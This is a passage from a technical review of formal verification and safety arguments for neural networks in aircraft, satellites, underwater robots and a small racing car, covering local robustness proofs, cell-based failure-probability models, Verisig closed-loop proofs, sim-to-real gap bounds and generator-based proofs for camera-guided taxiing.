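- Removing up to half the data points made little difference for most classes.
- Poisson noise was the hardest of the three random kinds, and uniform noise the easiest.
- The networks did better when Longuet and colleagues counted only whether an anomaly was detected, ignoring its urgency.

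The robustness checks covered only series that the algorithm had classified correctly. In the validation data, it classified 14.4% of the most urgent D anomalies as medium urgency. The robustness rates exclude those series, although a network can be stable around a misclassified series and underrate its urgency every time. The rates therefore apply only to correctly classified series, and a safety argument would have to combine them with the error rate.

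### Between the chosen points

Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that proofs at a finite number of points do not establish stability over a continuous operating domain. Kirov and colleagues replaced properties of the whole domain with a representative set of local properties at the test points, and left measuring the resulting error to future work.

Local proofs leave a very large part of a high-dimensional input space uncovered. If each of Airbus's 216 loads ranged from −1 to 1, a box of ±5% around a test point would span at most 5% of the range in each dimension, and so at most about one part in 10²⁸¹ of the total volume. That figure greatly exaggerates the practical gap, because real flights produce only a tiny share of the possible load combinations. A developer could measure the gap by recording new flights and counting how many fall inside a proved box. The count might well be close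 to zero, because all 216 loads would have to be within 5% of the same test point.

The 1,000 points are more useful as a sample. Ducoffe and colleagues say the points are representative of the operating domain, so the share of stable points estimates how often the network will be stable in use. This statistical estimate doesn't cover how often the predictions are accurate. In the Collins talk *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière presents a method for bounding the error on unseen inputs with a mathematical guarantee instead of the usual statistical confidence level. Such a bound would be closer to the evidence needed for the bearing claim.

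Longuet and colleagues also proved results that do not depend on chosen points. For anomaly C, they searched for conditions on a histogram that guarantee its class, such as limits on each bin and on a weighted sum of the bins. They found such conditions for "no C", low urgency and high urgency, but not for medium urgency or any class of anomaly D. The weighted-sum limits they chose excluded 30 of the low-urgency histograms (11%) and 4 of the "no C" histograms (1.3%).

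These proofs avoid the problem with the envelope if the satellite checks the conditions on each histogram as it arrives, because it then does not need to predict the histogram. However, wherever the conditions hold, they alone determine the class, so the network is needed only for histograms the proof does not cover.

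## Image classifiers: from robust points to a failure probability

An image classifier can have hundreds of thousands of inputs, compared with a few hundred for a bearing estimator. Verifiers can still prove that its answer stays the same under small changes to one picture. But a claim about a hazard, such as a vehicle hitting an object that the classifier misidentified, also needs an estimate of how often the classifier gives a wrong answer in use.

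### Two Boeing networks

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues checked two networks that Boeing developed for a US defence research programme. Their verifier, Venus, is sound and complete. Like the exact solver in the Airbus study, it turns each question into a mixed-integer linear program.

The larger network labels an object in an aircraft's path as a vehicle, a person or something novel. It computes a score for "vehicle" and one for "person", and reports a novel object if neither score reaches its threshold. Boeing trained it only on pictures of vehicles and people, and used pictures of aeroplanes as the novel objects in testing. Each picture has 255 × 255 pixels in three colours, which makes 195,075 inputs, and the network has about 100,000 neurons.

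Kouvaros and colleagues picked 20 pictures at random from those that the network classified correctly. For each one they asked whether the answer stays the same when every input changes by up to ε, and they gave Venus two hours to decide:

| ε | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs took 40 to 45 minutes each on average. Kouvaros and colleagues write that more time would certify the remaining pictures, because Venus is complete. But completeness guarantees only an eventual answer, which may be "violated", as it was for all ten pictures that Venus settled at 0.01.

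The proved regions are also smaller than they look. An ordinary digital picture stores brightness in 256 levels. If the network's inputs run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 does not reach the next level. The original is therefore the only stored picture in such a region, and a developer could check it by running the network once. The proof does also cover in-between values, which can arise when software resizes a picture. Venus proved no regions at 0.01, which is large enough to include other storable pictures.

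The checks also left out every picture the network got wrong. Boeing set the thresholds to balance a false-alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%, and for most hazards that 30% matters more than the network's robustness on the other pictures.

The second network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It estimates the probability of a collision from the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of a vehicle on the ground, and the aircraft abandons the landing if the estimate exceeds 0.75. The network has only eight inputs and 256 ReLU units, so Venus settled every question in under a second. The network never wrongly ordered the aircraft to abandon the landing for inputs within ε of 50 simulated approaches that had ended safely, even with ε at 1.5. For inputs within ε of 50 approaches that had ended in a collision, it kept its warning in 48 cases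 with ε up to 0.5, but in only 45 with ε at 1.5.

The five failures are in the dangerous direction, because the aircraft would carry on landing. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that some may be correct answers, since a large enough change to the inputs can turn a collision into a safe pass. As with the Airbus stress model, running the simulator on each counterexample would show whether they are. The team also varied one input at a time, which is closer to the effect of a single faulty sensor. With ε at 1, varying the vehicle's speed caused three violations and varying each other input caused one.

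### Fog, glare and unfamiliar objects

Fog changes a picture far more than these bounds allow. A simple model mixes each pixel value x with the brightness A of the fog:

x′ = (1 − t)·x + t·A

Here t runs from 0 (clear air) to 1 (nothing visible). With A = 0.8 and t = 0.3, a dark pixel rises by 0.18, from 0.2 to 0.38, which is 18 times the largest change in the Boeing detector study. If ε were raised to 0.18, the region would include pictures with heavy speckle in every pixel and others in which a faint object has vanished, so hardly any useful network would satisfy the property.

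Varying only t gives a much smaller set, a single line of pictures from clear to foggy. The formula is linear in t, so the network becomes a function of one number, like the warehouse cart's network. A verifier can then split the range of t into pieces. As with the road-sign detector's fog check, each proof depends on the fog formula and covers only one scene. Glare needs a different formula because it raises one patch of pixels to full brightness and leaves the rest unchanged.

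No formula turns a picture of a lorry into a picture of an object that nobody has photographed. A proof around one picture of an aeroplane shows that the Boeing detector would still report slightly altered copies of that picture as novel, but it gives no evidence about a different aeroplane.

Kouvaros and colleagues call for properties that cover rotations and changes in contrast and saturation. Later work has gone in this direction. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with changes of perspective, and *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) with steering in conditions that nobody drove in. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checks two driving networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, against five specifications, with and without image augmentations. Both networks passed every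 specification without augmentations, but NvidiaNet failed one with them. The paper concludes that ResNet18 is more robust, but one failed specification is weak evidence for a general ranking.

Another way to cover more inputs is to enlarge the proved regions. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a method that groups recorded inputs with the same label into clusters and proves that the label holds within some radius of each cluster's centre. They expect these regions to be larger than regions around single points, and suggest that a system could check at run time whether an input falls inside one.

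### Adding up the cells

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) connects proved regions to a failure probability. If every input is equally likely and the network is correct throughout the proved regions, the probability of an error on the next input is at most the share of the input space outside those regions.

Dong and colleagues, with Zhao as a co-author, developed this into a general model. They divide the inputs into small cells. Each cell i has a weight wᵢ, the probability that the next input in real use falls into it, and a failure rate λᵢ, the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall failure probability per input is

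λ = Σᵢ wᵢ·λᵢ

The weights come from the usage profile, a probability distribution over the inputs the system will receive. Dong and colleagues estimate it from recorded data by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each recorded input and adds up the bumps.

Suppose a verifier has proved the network correct on cells that hold 99% of usage, and nobody knows anything about the others. The failure rate is 0 in the proved cells and could be as high as 1 elsewhere, so

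λ ≤ 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

A proof that covers 99% of usage cannot by itself bound the failure probability below 0.01. An underwater vehicle that meets 200 objects on a mission could therefore misread two of them on average. To reach 0.0001 by proof alone, the developer would have to cover 99.99% of usage. If tests also showed that the network fails on at most 5% of inputs from the unproved cells, the bound would fall to 0.0005. The unproved 1% probably contains much of the fog, glare and unfamiliar objects, so a failure rate measured in easy conditions is a poor guide to it.

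The bound of 0.01 also assumes that the verifier is sound and that neighbouring inputs share the same true label. Zhao and colleagues want assessors to quantify their doubt about such assumptions. If an assessor sees a 10% chance that one of them is false, and knows nothing about the failure rate in that case, the bound on the overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, of which 0.1 comes from the doubt.

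Records from operation can reduce the doubt. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable beliefs that fit what the assessor has stated. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.01, and the safety requirement is at most 0.02. The least favourable case puts the 90% at exactly 0.01 and the other 10% just above 0.02. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the system meets the requirement by 0.99/0.98. After 100 correct answers in a row, the confidence is about 96%, and after 300 it is 99.5%. This requires someone to check every answer, and it assumes that inputs are independent and conditions do not change. Zhao and colleagues list both assumptions as open problems.

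### Whether a verifier can prove a whole cell

Dong and colleagues choose the cell size from the data. They measure how close differently labelled examples are to each other and make the cells small enough that two labels should not occur in one cell. This gave a radius of 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 0.06 for an underwater robot's camera.

Dong and colleagues suggest counting the unproved part of a cell as failures, in proportion to its volume. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so a proved box with 99% of the cell's radius fills only 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%, of the cell's volume. A proof that stops even 1% short of the full radius therefore barely lowers the estimated failure probability.

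Current verifiers are a long way from that for ordinary image networks. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on several small networks, with up to about 1,000 pictures each. The shares below are of the pictures with a recorded result:

| Data | ReLU units | ε | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
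| MNIST | 512 | 0.03 | 30% | 70% | under 1% |
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.03 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| MNIST | 1,536 | 0.03 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| MNIST | 1,536 | 0.05 | 12% | 60% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,770 | 0.03 | 1% | 94% | 5% |

Tripling the size of the MNIST network raised the share of undecided cases from under 1% to 15%, at a tenth of the cell radius that Dong and colleagues use. Most of the other cases are violations, which a faster verifier would not change.

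Verifiers have no single limit on network size, because the region matters as much as the network. In 2021, Venus proved properties of networks with about 100,000 neurons, but only for changes smaller than one brightness level. The two driving networks, one of them 18 layers deep, each took less than a second to verify. The 2025 verifier competition reported by Kaulen and colleagues had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, which pair different networks with different properties, so a tool's overall score does not give a maximum network size either.

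### Violations that an expert would not call errors

Some of the violations in the table are not mistakes. If a badly written 0 also looks like a 6, a tiny change might make the network answer 6. This violates the robustness property, but a person might accept either answer. Afzal and colleagues call this a false positive and set out to measure how common it is.

Thousands of counterexamples were too many to inspect by hand, so a panel of other networks classified them, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counts as acceptable if about 30% of the panel chooses it. On the smallest MNIST network, with ε at 0.03, the network's label was acceptable in 48 of 695 violations (6.9%). On one CIFAR-10 network, it was acceptable in 12 of 615 (2%).

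They then checked these cases by eye and found that the panel had missed some. By their counts, 79 of the 695 MNIST violations (11.4%, though the paper prints 12.86%) and 35 of the 615 CIFAR-10 violations (5.7%) were not errors. A revised property, which lets the network give any label the panel accepts for the original picture, reduced the MNIST share to 3.2% and raised the number of proved pictures from 294 to 307.

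A developer who cites the number of violations therefore somewhat overstates the number of errors, at least for handwritten digits, though about nine in ten violations were real. The opposite mistake, in which the verifier reports "proved" for a wrong answer, is more dangerous. It happens, for example, when a small change really does turn a 0 into a 6 and the network still answers 0. Afzal and colleagues did not look for such cases.

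These results bear on the assumption that each cell has one true label. An ambiguous picture has two acceptable labels, but the cell model counts one of them as a failure, which makes the estimated failure probability too high. Cells with no recorded data can make it too low, because Dong and colleagues label them by sampling points in the cell and taking the network's majority answer. If the network is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the model counts no failures there. They acknowledge that trusting the majority answer is a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label more data.

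### Failure rates from sampling

Because proofs over whole cells are infeasible, Dong and colleagues estimate the failure rates by sampling. They draw random points in a cell, assuming that all points in it are equally likely, and count the misclassifications. For large images they also sample which cells to test. This gives a statistical estimate, unlike the bound on collision probability for VerticalCAS, which used a verifier's result for every cell.

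| | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent real use, so the test error should also estimate the failure probability. For the MNIST network trained normally, rather than adversarially (on pictures altered to mislead it), the two estimates differ by a factor of about 50. Dong and colleagues point to very uneven usage weights as an explanation. The cell centres may also contribute, because they are pictures that a second network has compressed and rebuilt, which probably makes them cleaner than real handwriting.

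For CIFAR-10 the difference is reversed, probably because random noise of up to 0.1 in every pixel causes a normally trained network to make errors. The test does not show whether a real camera produces such noise. In another test, on a medical decision tool, the estimated failure probability rose as the cells grew. The true probability of failure in use does not depend on how an analyst draws the cells, so an assessor would need evidence that the inputs within a cell vary as the model assumes.

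One printed confidence bound also needs checking. For a two-dimensional example with 62,500 cells, Dong and colleagues give an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula, which uses the square root of the variance, gives an upper bound of about 0.0088. Either the variance column lists standard deviations or the printed bound is too low by nearly half.

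Dong and colleagues applied the model to two robots. The first is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes from a safe distance. It uses the YOLOv3 network to recognise six kinds of object. Adversarial training lowered the network's estimated failure probability, but its average detection score on test pictures fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The second is a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and its score for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can cancel the gain in robustness and make the classifier less reliable overall. They plot the estimates for both vehicles, which level off as the number of sampled cells grows, but do not compare either with a required value.

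### Where the number goes in the safety argument

Dong and colleagues write their argument as claims, arguments and evidence, a notation similar to Goal Structuring Notation. For the underwater vehicle, the path from the hazard down to the number is:

1. A structured review of what could go wrong finds that a misclassified object can lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance or a collision.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, links "the classifier misreads an object" to "the vehicle loses its safe distance".
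3. Working back down the tree from a tolerable probability of the hazard gives the highest failure probability that the classifier may have.
4. The claim about the classifier is that λ is below this value with a stated confidence. Four lower claims support it, on the cells, the usage profile, the failure rates and the sum. The modelling assumptions appear as side-claims that need their own evidence.

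In this argument, each input is the image in which an object first comes into view, so each object is counted once. This makes the inputs closer to independent than successive video frames would be, and it matches the fault tree, where the event of interest is the misclassification of one object. Classification is only one of four parts of the detection task. The vehicle must also locate the object, detect it in time and keep track of it, and Dong and colleagues leave those three claims undeveloped.

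Step 3 requires a tolerable probability for the hazard. Dong and colleagues propose basing this on the safety record of human divers and of people who steer underwater robots remotely. Data on that record may be scarce, and the researchers urge manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting it.

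## A small racing car: proved safe in a model, then driven

The closed-loop proofs for collision avoidance hold for modelled aircraft. Such a proof is easier to compare with reality for a very small vehicle, because a crash costs little. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) proved that neural-network controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car were safe in a model of the car and its surroundings, then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one.

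### The car, the scanner and their models

The car, an F1/10, can reach 40 miles per hour, but Ivanov and colleagues fixed the throttle so that its speed levelled off at about 2.4 metres per second. The network controls only the steering, up to 15 degrees either way, and updates it ten times a second. The track is a square of hallways with 90-degree right turns.

The networks' only input came from a laser scanner (LiDAR), which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays over 270 degrees, but the networks used only 21, 41 or 61 of them.

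The plant model describes the car by its position (x, y), speed v and heading θ. With steering angle δ, and constants that Ivanov and colleagues identified for the car, the rates of change are:

x′ = v·cos θ
y′ = v·sin θ
v′ = 1.633·(2.4 − v)
θ′ = (v / 0.45)·tan δ

At full steering, the modelled car follows a circle with a radius of about 1.7 metres. The model assumes that the car always moves in the direction it points. Ivanov and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy from this assumption at low speed, but the model would be less accurate on a slippery floor. For *Race to Recovery* (2026), researchers put 3D-printed covers on the tyres of the same kind of car and drove it on smooth epoxy, which made it hard to control even at low speed.

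The sensor model calculates which wall each ray hits. The reading is the distance to that wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the wall's perpendicular, up to a range of 5 metres. Small errors in heading change the reading a lot when a ray runs almost parallel to a wall. If the wall is 1 metre away, a ray at 75 degrees to the perpendicular gives a reading of 3.86 metres, and a ray at 77 degrees gives 4.45 metres.

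### Turning the network into a hybrid system

Verifiers like Reluplex work on networks made of linear pieces, so they cannot handle the sines and cosines in the car's equations. Tools that analyse hybrid systems can handle them. A hybrid system has several modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for jumping between modes. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to write a network as a hybrid system, so that one tool can analyse the network and the car together.

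Their method needs smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The racing-car networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a unit's weighted input is a, and define g(t) = tanh(t·a). Then

g(0) = 0, g′ = a·(1 − g²), g(1) = tanh(a)

Following this differential equation for one unit of artificial time therefore gives the unit's output. If a lies between 0.5 and 0.6, g starts at 0 and ends between 0.462 and 0.537. Verisig gives each layer its own mode:

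1. Compute every unit's weighted input from the previous layer's outputs, and set g and t to zero.
2. Follow the differential equations until t = 1.
3. Jump to the next layer's mode and repeat.
4. After the last layer, use the output as the steering angle, run the car's equations for a tenth of a second, compute the new scan and start again.

The rewriting is exact, but Flow\*, the tool that then computes the reachable sets, approximates each one by a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error.

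### What Verisig proved

In the proofs, the car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of a hallway and drives for 7 seconds, which takes it around the first turn to about the middle of the next hallway. The property to be proved is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 controllers with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, a later variant of DDPG designed to train more stably. Each controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. Verisig cut the starting range into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and proved the property for each slice separately, using thinner slices if a proof failed.

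Verisig proved 7 of the 12 controllers with 21 rays safe. The average time per slice ranged from 1 to 2.4 hours, so a whole proof took about 42 to 115 processor-hours. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 slices for the smaller network, at an average of 3.3 hours each, but the other two did not finish within 24 hours. It failed on the larger 41-ray network and on both networks with 61 rays. The largest scan it could handle therefore had about 4% of the scanner's rays.

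Verisig spent only about 10% of its run time on the network. It spent most of the rest on the car and the scanner, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately.

### What happened in the hallway

Ivanov and colleagues drove each 21-ray controller ten times in the hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

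| Training | Units per layer | Verisig's result | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | proved, 0.2 cm slices | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG | 64 | proved, 0.2 cm slices | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG | 64 | not finished | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | not finished | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | not finished | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG | 128 | not finished | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 | 64 | proved, 0.5 cm slices | 8 | 9 |
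| TD3 | 64 | proved, 0.5 cm slices | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | proved, 0.5 cm slices | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | proved, 0.5 cm slices | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | proved, 0.5 cm slices | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | tool crashed | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, the proved controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the unproved ones in 45 of 50 (90%). Ivanov and colleagues write that the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance" in this setting, but the two rates are almost the same. The results support the weaker claim that the car usually drives safely where the scanner model is accurate.

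In the unmodified hallway, one controller that had been proved safe crashed in all ten runs. The training algorithm mattered far more there than whether a controller had a proof. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Among the DDPG controllers, the two with proofs were safe in 2 of 20 runs, and the four without were safe in 20 of 40.

The width of the slices may be a better warning sign than the verification result. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs thinner slices may be less robust, and the two proved controllers that needed them did badly. This sign is unreliable, though, because the third DDPG controller failed verification even with 0.1-centimetre slices but was safe in 8 of 10 runs. Similarly, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, enlarge a controller's safe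 operating region during training, check it statistically, and treat its final size as a measure of quality before deployment.

The scanner caused most of the crashes. When a ray reflects off a shiny surface, the scanner detects nothing in that direction, so the network may steer towards a wall. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. The share of safe runs fell to 24% for the controller that had crashed in all ten real runs, and to 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 controllers. The researchers tried to train a network that could cope with missing rays, but did not succeed.

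A developer could add missing rays to the sensor model and try the proof again. If any five of the 21 rays may drop out, there are 20,349 combinations to consider at every step, so the proof would be much harder. For these controllers the proof would also fail, because they crash in the simulation with missing rays.

### The premise that connects the two cars

To use a proof about the modelled car as evidence about the real one, a safety argument needs a limit on how far apart the two can get. Let p(t) be the real car's position and m(t) the modelled car's position after the same start. Let R(t) be the reachable set and U the unsafe region. Suppose that:

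- the distance between p(t) and m(t) is at most d at every moment of the run;
- R(t) contains m(t), which the proof guarantees;
- no point of R(t) is within d of U.

Then p(t) is never in U, because otherwise m(t) would be a point of R(t) within d of U, which the third condition rules out. Enlarging R(t) by d, instead of enlarging U, gives the same result. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses this second form for a different mismatch, between a controller and a network that approximates it.

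Verisig proved that the modelled car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls, so the conditions hold for any d below 0.3. Suppose tests show that the mismatch d is 0.12 metres. The real car then stays at least 0.18 metres from the walls, which is 40% less than the proved margin.

The car's size further reduces the margin. The model treats the car as a single point, but its front is 0.225 metres ahead of its centre of mass. If the 0.3 metres is measured from the centre of mass, which seems likely, a car heading straight at the wall has at most 0.075 metres to spare. A d of 0.12 metres would then allow a collision. A car driving parallel to the wall has more room, so a careful argument would be based on the car's outline and heading instead of one distance.

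Ivanov and colleagues recorded only whether the car crashed, which is not enough to determine d. However, if the runs began within the verified range, d exceeded the margin whenever a proved controller crashed. Proved controllers crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 with them uncovered.

### Measuring d

No proof can supply d, because it compares equations with a physical car. It has to come from tests, and tests give a bound only with some probability and confidence. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use the largest gap seen in N independent samples. A new sample stays within that gap with probability at least 1 − ε, and the confidence in this statement is

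1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

The same formula works for whole runs if each sample is the largest distance between the real and modelled car in one run. With 10 runs, the confidence that at least 95% of future runs will stay within the measured d is only 40%. It takes 59 runs to reach 95% confidence, and 2,995 runs for the same confidence about 99.9% of future runs. So although the proof holds for every starting position in the model, 59 test runs support a safety claim about only 95% of real runs, with 95% confidence.

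The formula also assumes that future runs come from the same conditions as the tests. A value of d measured with the reflective surfaces covered is not evidence about the unmodified hallway, where one controller had no safe runs, compared with nine in ten when the surfaces were covered.

Engineers also have to measure d with the network in control. If they replay a fixed list of steering commands to the car and the model, they miss the network's reactions to different scans, which can push the car and the model further apart. Akella and colleagues avoid this by measuring the gap over a single step and adding it to the model as a disturbance at every step when they check the controller. They used this on small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, and the controllers worked on the hardware without further tuning.

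The car's 7-second run has 70 steps, so even a gap of 1 centimetre per step could grow to 70 centimetres if nothing corrected it, more than twice the proved margin. The controller normally corrects the gap, but the verifier has to prove this, and the disturbance makes the reachable sets larger.

Another option is to compare one number per run instead of whole paths. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames score each run by how far the system stays from failure, and subtract the gap between real and simulated scores from the worst simulated score. For the car, the score could be the smallest distance to a wall. This is easier to measure than d, but their result is a lower bound on the average score under the worst conditions, so a single run can score below it.

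### Recent bounds on the mismatch

A single d has to cover the place on the track where the model is least accurate, even if the model is accurate nearly everywhere else. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, instead compute a bound that depends on the state and the command, and they also allow for randomness. In their 1,000 runs from one starting point in a more detailed simulator, a robot using a controller designed for a gap without randomness hit an obstacle 44 times.

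To estimate the gap, they run the simulator n times from each sampled state and average the results. If the variance is at most V, the chance that the average is off by more than an allowance a is at most V/(a²·n). With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and an allowance of 1 centimetre, 100 repeats keep that chance to at most 1%. The bound applies to the average next state, so individual steps can deviate further. It also compares a simple model with a better simulator, which they assume is close to reality. The bound depends only on the state and the command, so although their controllers are not neural networks, it could also apply to a network that chooses from a fixed list of commands.

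Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, returned to the racing car and its scanner. In their version, a convolutional network and a filter estimate the car's position relative to a reference path, and a simple rule steers. They do not analyse the network. They bound its error statistically and give the bound to Verisig as a disturbance:

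1. Simulate 2,000 runs and use half of them to divide the track into regions. The errors are largest near the corner.
2. In each region, record the largest error of each of the other 1,000 runs, and take a high percentile of these as the region's bound. This method is called conformal prediction.
3. Choose the percentiles so that the chances of exceeding the bounds add up to at most 5% over all the regions.
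4. Run Verisig with the bounds for 50 steps, or 5 seconds.

With nine regions, Verisig took about 212 hours to prove, with 95% confidence, that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls. In 2,000 further simulated runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 97.5% of the time. The network's size hardly matters because the method does not analyse the network's internals. By contrast, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for reachability analysis of the network itself at hundreds of neurons.

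The 95% applies to new runs that resemble the recorded ones, and Geng and colleagues recorded all of their runs in a simulation whose equations leave out tyre slip. Reflective surfaces in a real hallway could produce errors larger than any in the simulated data. To make the same claim about a real car, they would have to record real runs and measure the car's true position with a separate system. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), which uses the same approach, lists as future work extending guarantees from a simulated or lab-tested system to the deployed one.

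A developer could also add a monitor that detects, while the car is driving, scans that the model does not cover. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) studies this in simulation, using a DDPG controller from the racing-car study with three or five rays missing. In a safety argument, a monitor could support the premise that the scanner behaves as modelled, but the car would need a safe response to an alarm. If the response is to stop, the stopping distance would have to fit within the proved margin.

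## Camera-guided taxiing: proofs that need a model of what the camera sees

The racing car's scanner model was inaccurate for shiny surfaces, but it was a formula that a verifier could use. A camera is much harder to model with a formula because it can produce many different pictures from the same position.

TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway or runway. It uses a camera image to estimate the cross-track error (the distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the centreline). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. The main hazard is that the aircraft runs off the side of the pavement.

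In a closed-loop proof for TaxiNet, the sensor model would have to give every picture the camera might take at a given position and heading. Each picture contains 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically.

Geometry can model part of what the camera sees. In an ideal camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide spans 45 pixels from 1,000 metres away and 90 pixels from 500 metres. This could help with landing, where the runway's outline matters most, but the formula leaves out shadows, skid marks, worn paint and wet concrete. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) cite a framework for vision-based landing among the closed-loop proofs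 for simple sensor readings, and judge that such proofs become intractable for cameras. Proofs that cover small pixel changes around one picture, like those for image classifiers, do not help either, because the whole picture changes as the aircraft moves.

### A generator in place of the camera

One way around the missing formula is to train a second network to produce the pictures. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. (The first author is Sydney Katz, who also led the work on collision probabilities for VerticalCAS.) Their position-estimating network is much smaller than Boeing's and takes a grey picture of only 8 × 16 pixels. From its estimates p (metres from the centreline) and θ (heading error), the controller computes a steering angle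 φ, with angles in degrees:

φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ

The method has six steps:

1. Record 10,000 simulator pictures at random positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees from it.
2. Train a generator to make a picture from a position, a heading and two extra numbers z₁ and z₂. A second network learns to tell generated pictures from recorded ones, and the generator learns to fool it. The extra numbers stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as how much of a painted dash is in view.
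3. Train a smaller generator, with four layers of 256 ReLU units, to copy the first, because most verifiers need networks made of linear pieces.
4. Feed the small generator's output into the position-estimating network. The combined network has only four inputs: position, heading, z₁ and z₂.
5. Divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the smallest and largest steering angle over all permitted values of z₁ and z₂.
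6. Use the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft can reach from each cell, as in the forward method for HorizontalCAS.

Suppose the aircraft is 4 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead. An exact estimate gives a steering angle of −2.96 degrees. If the network's position estimates over all the generated pictures range from 2.5 to 5 metres (invented numbers), the angle lies between −1.85 and −3.7 degrees. The proof allows any angle in that range at every step, so it covers errors that persist from one picture to the next. The aircraft has to recover even if the network always underestimates its offset.

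Katz and colleagues proved two properties. First, an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves the runway. The only starting states on the runway for which they did not prove this are near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. Second, an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

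The second result does not imply the first. The second result's starting states include an aircraft at the edge, 10 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees outwards. Even with perfect estimates, the steering formula would take this aircraft about 0.4 metres over the edge before turning it back. A safety argument about running off the runway should therefore cite the first result.

### Pictures the generator cannot make

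Katz and colleagues acknowledge that both guarantees hold only for pictures the generator can make. To measure how well the generator covers the 10,000 recorded pictures, they computed the distance from each one to the nearest generated picture for the same state, where a distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from white to black. They note that the generator is unlikely to reproduce any recorded picture exactly, so the proof, read literally, covers few or none of them.

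A developer could close this gap in much the same way as the distance d closed the gap between the real and modelled racing cars. Two conditions would be enough:

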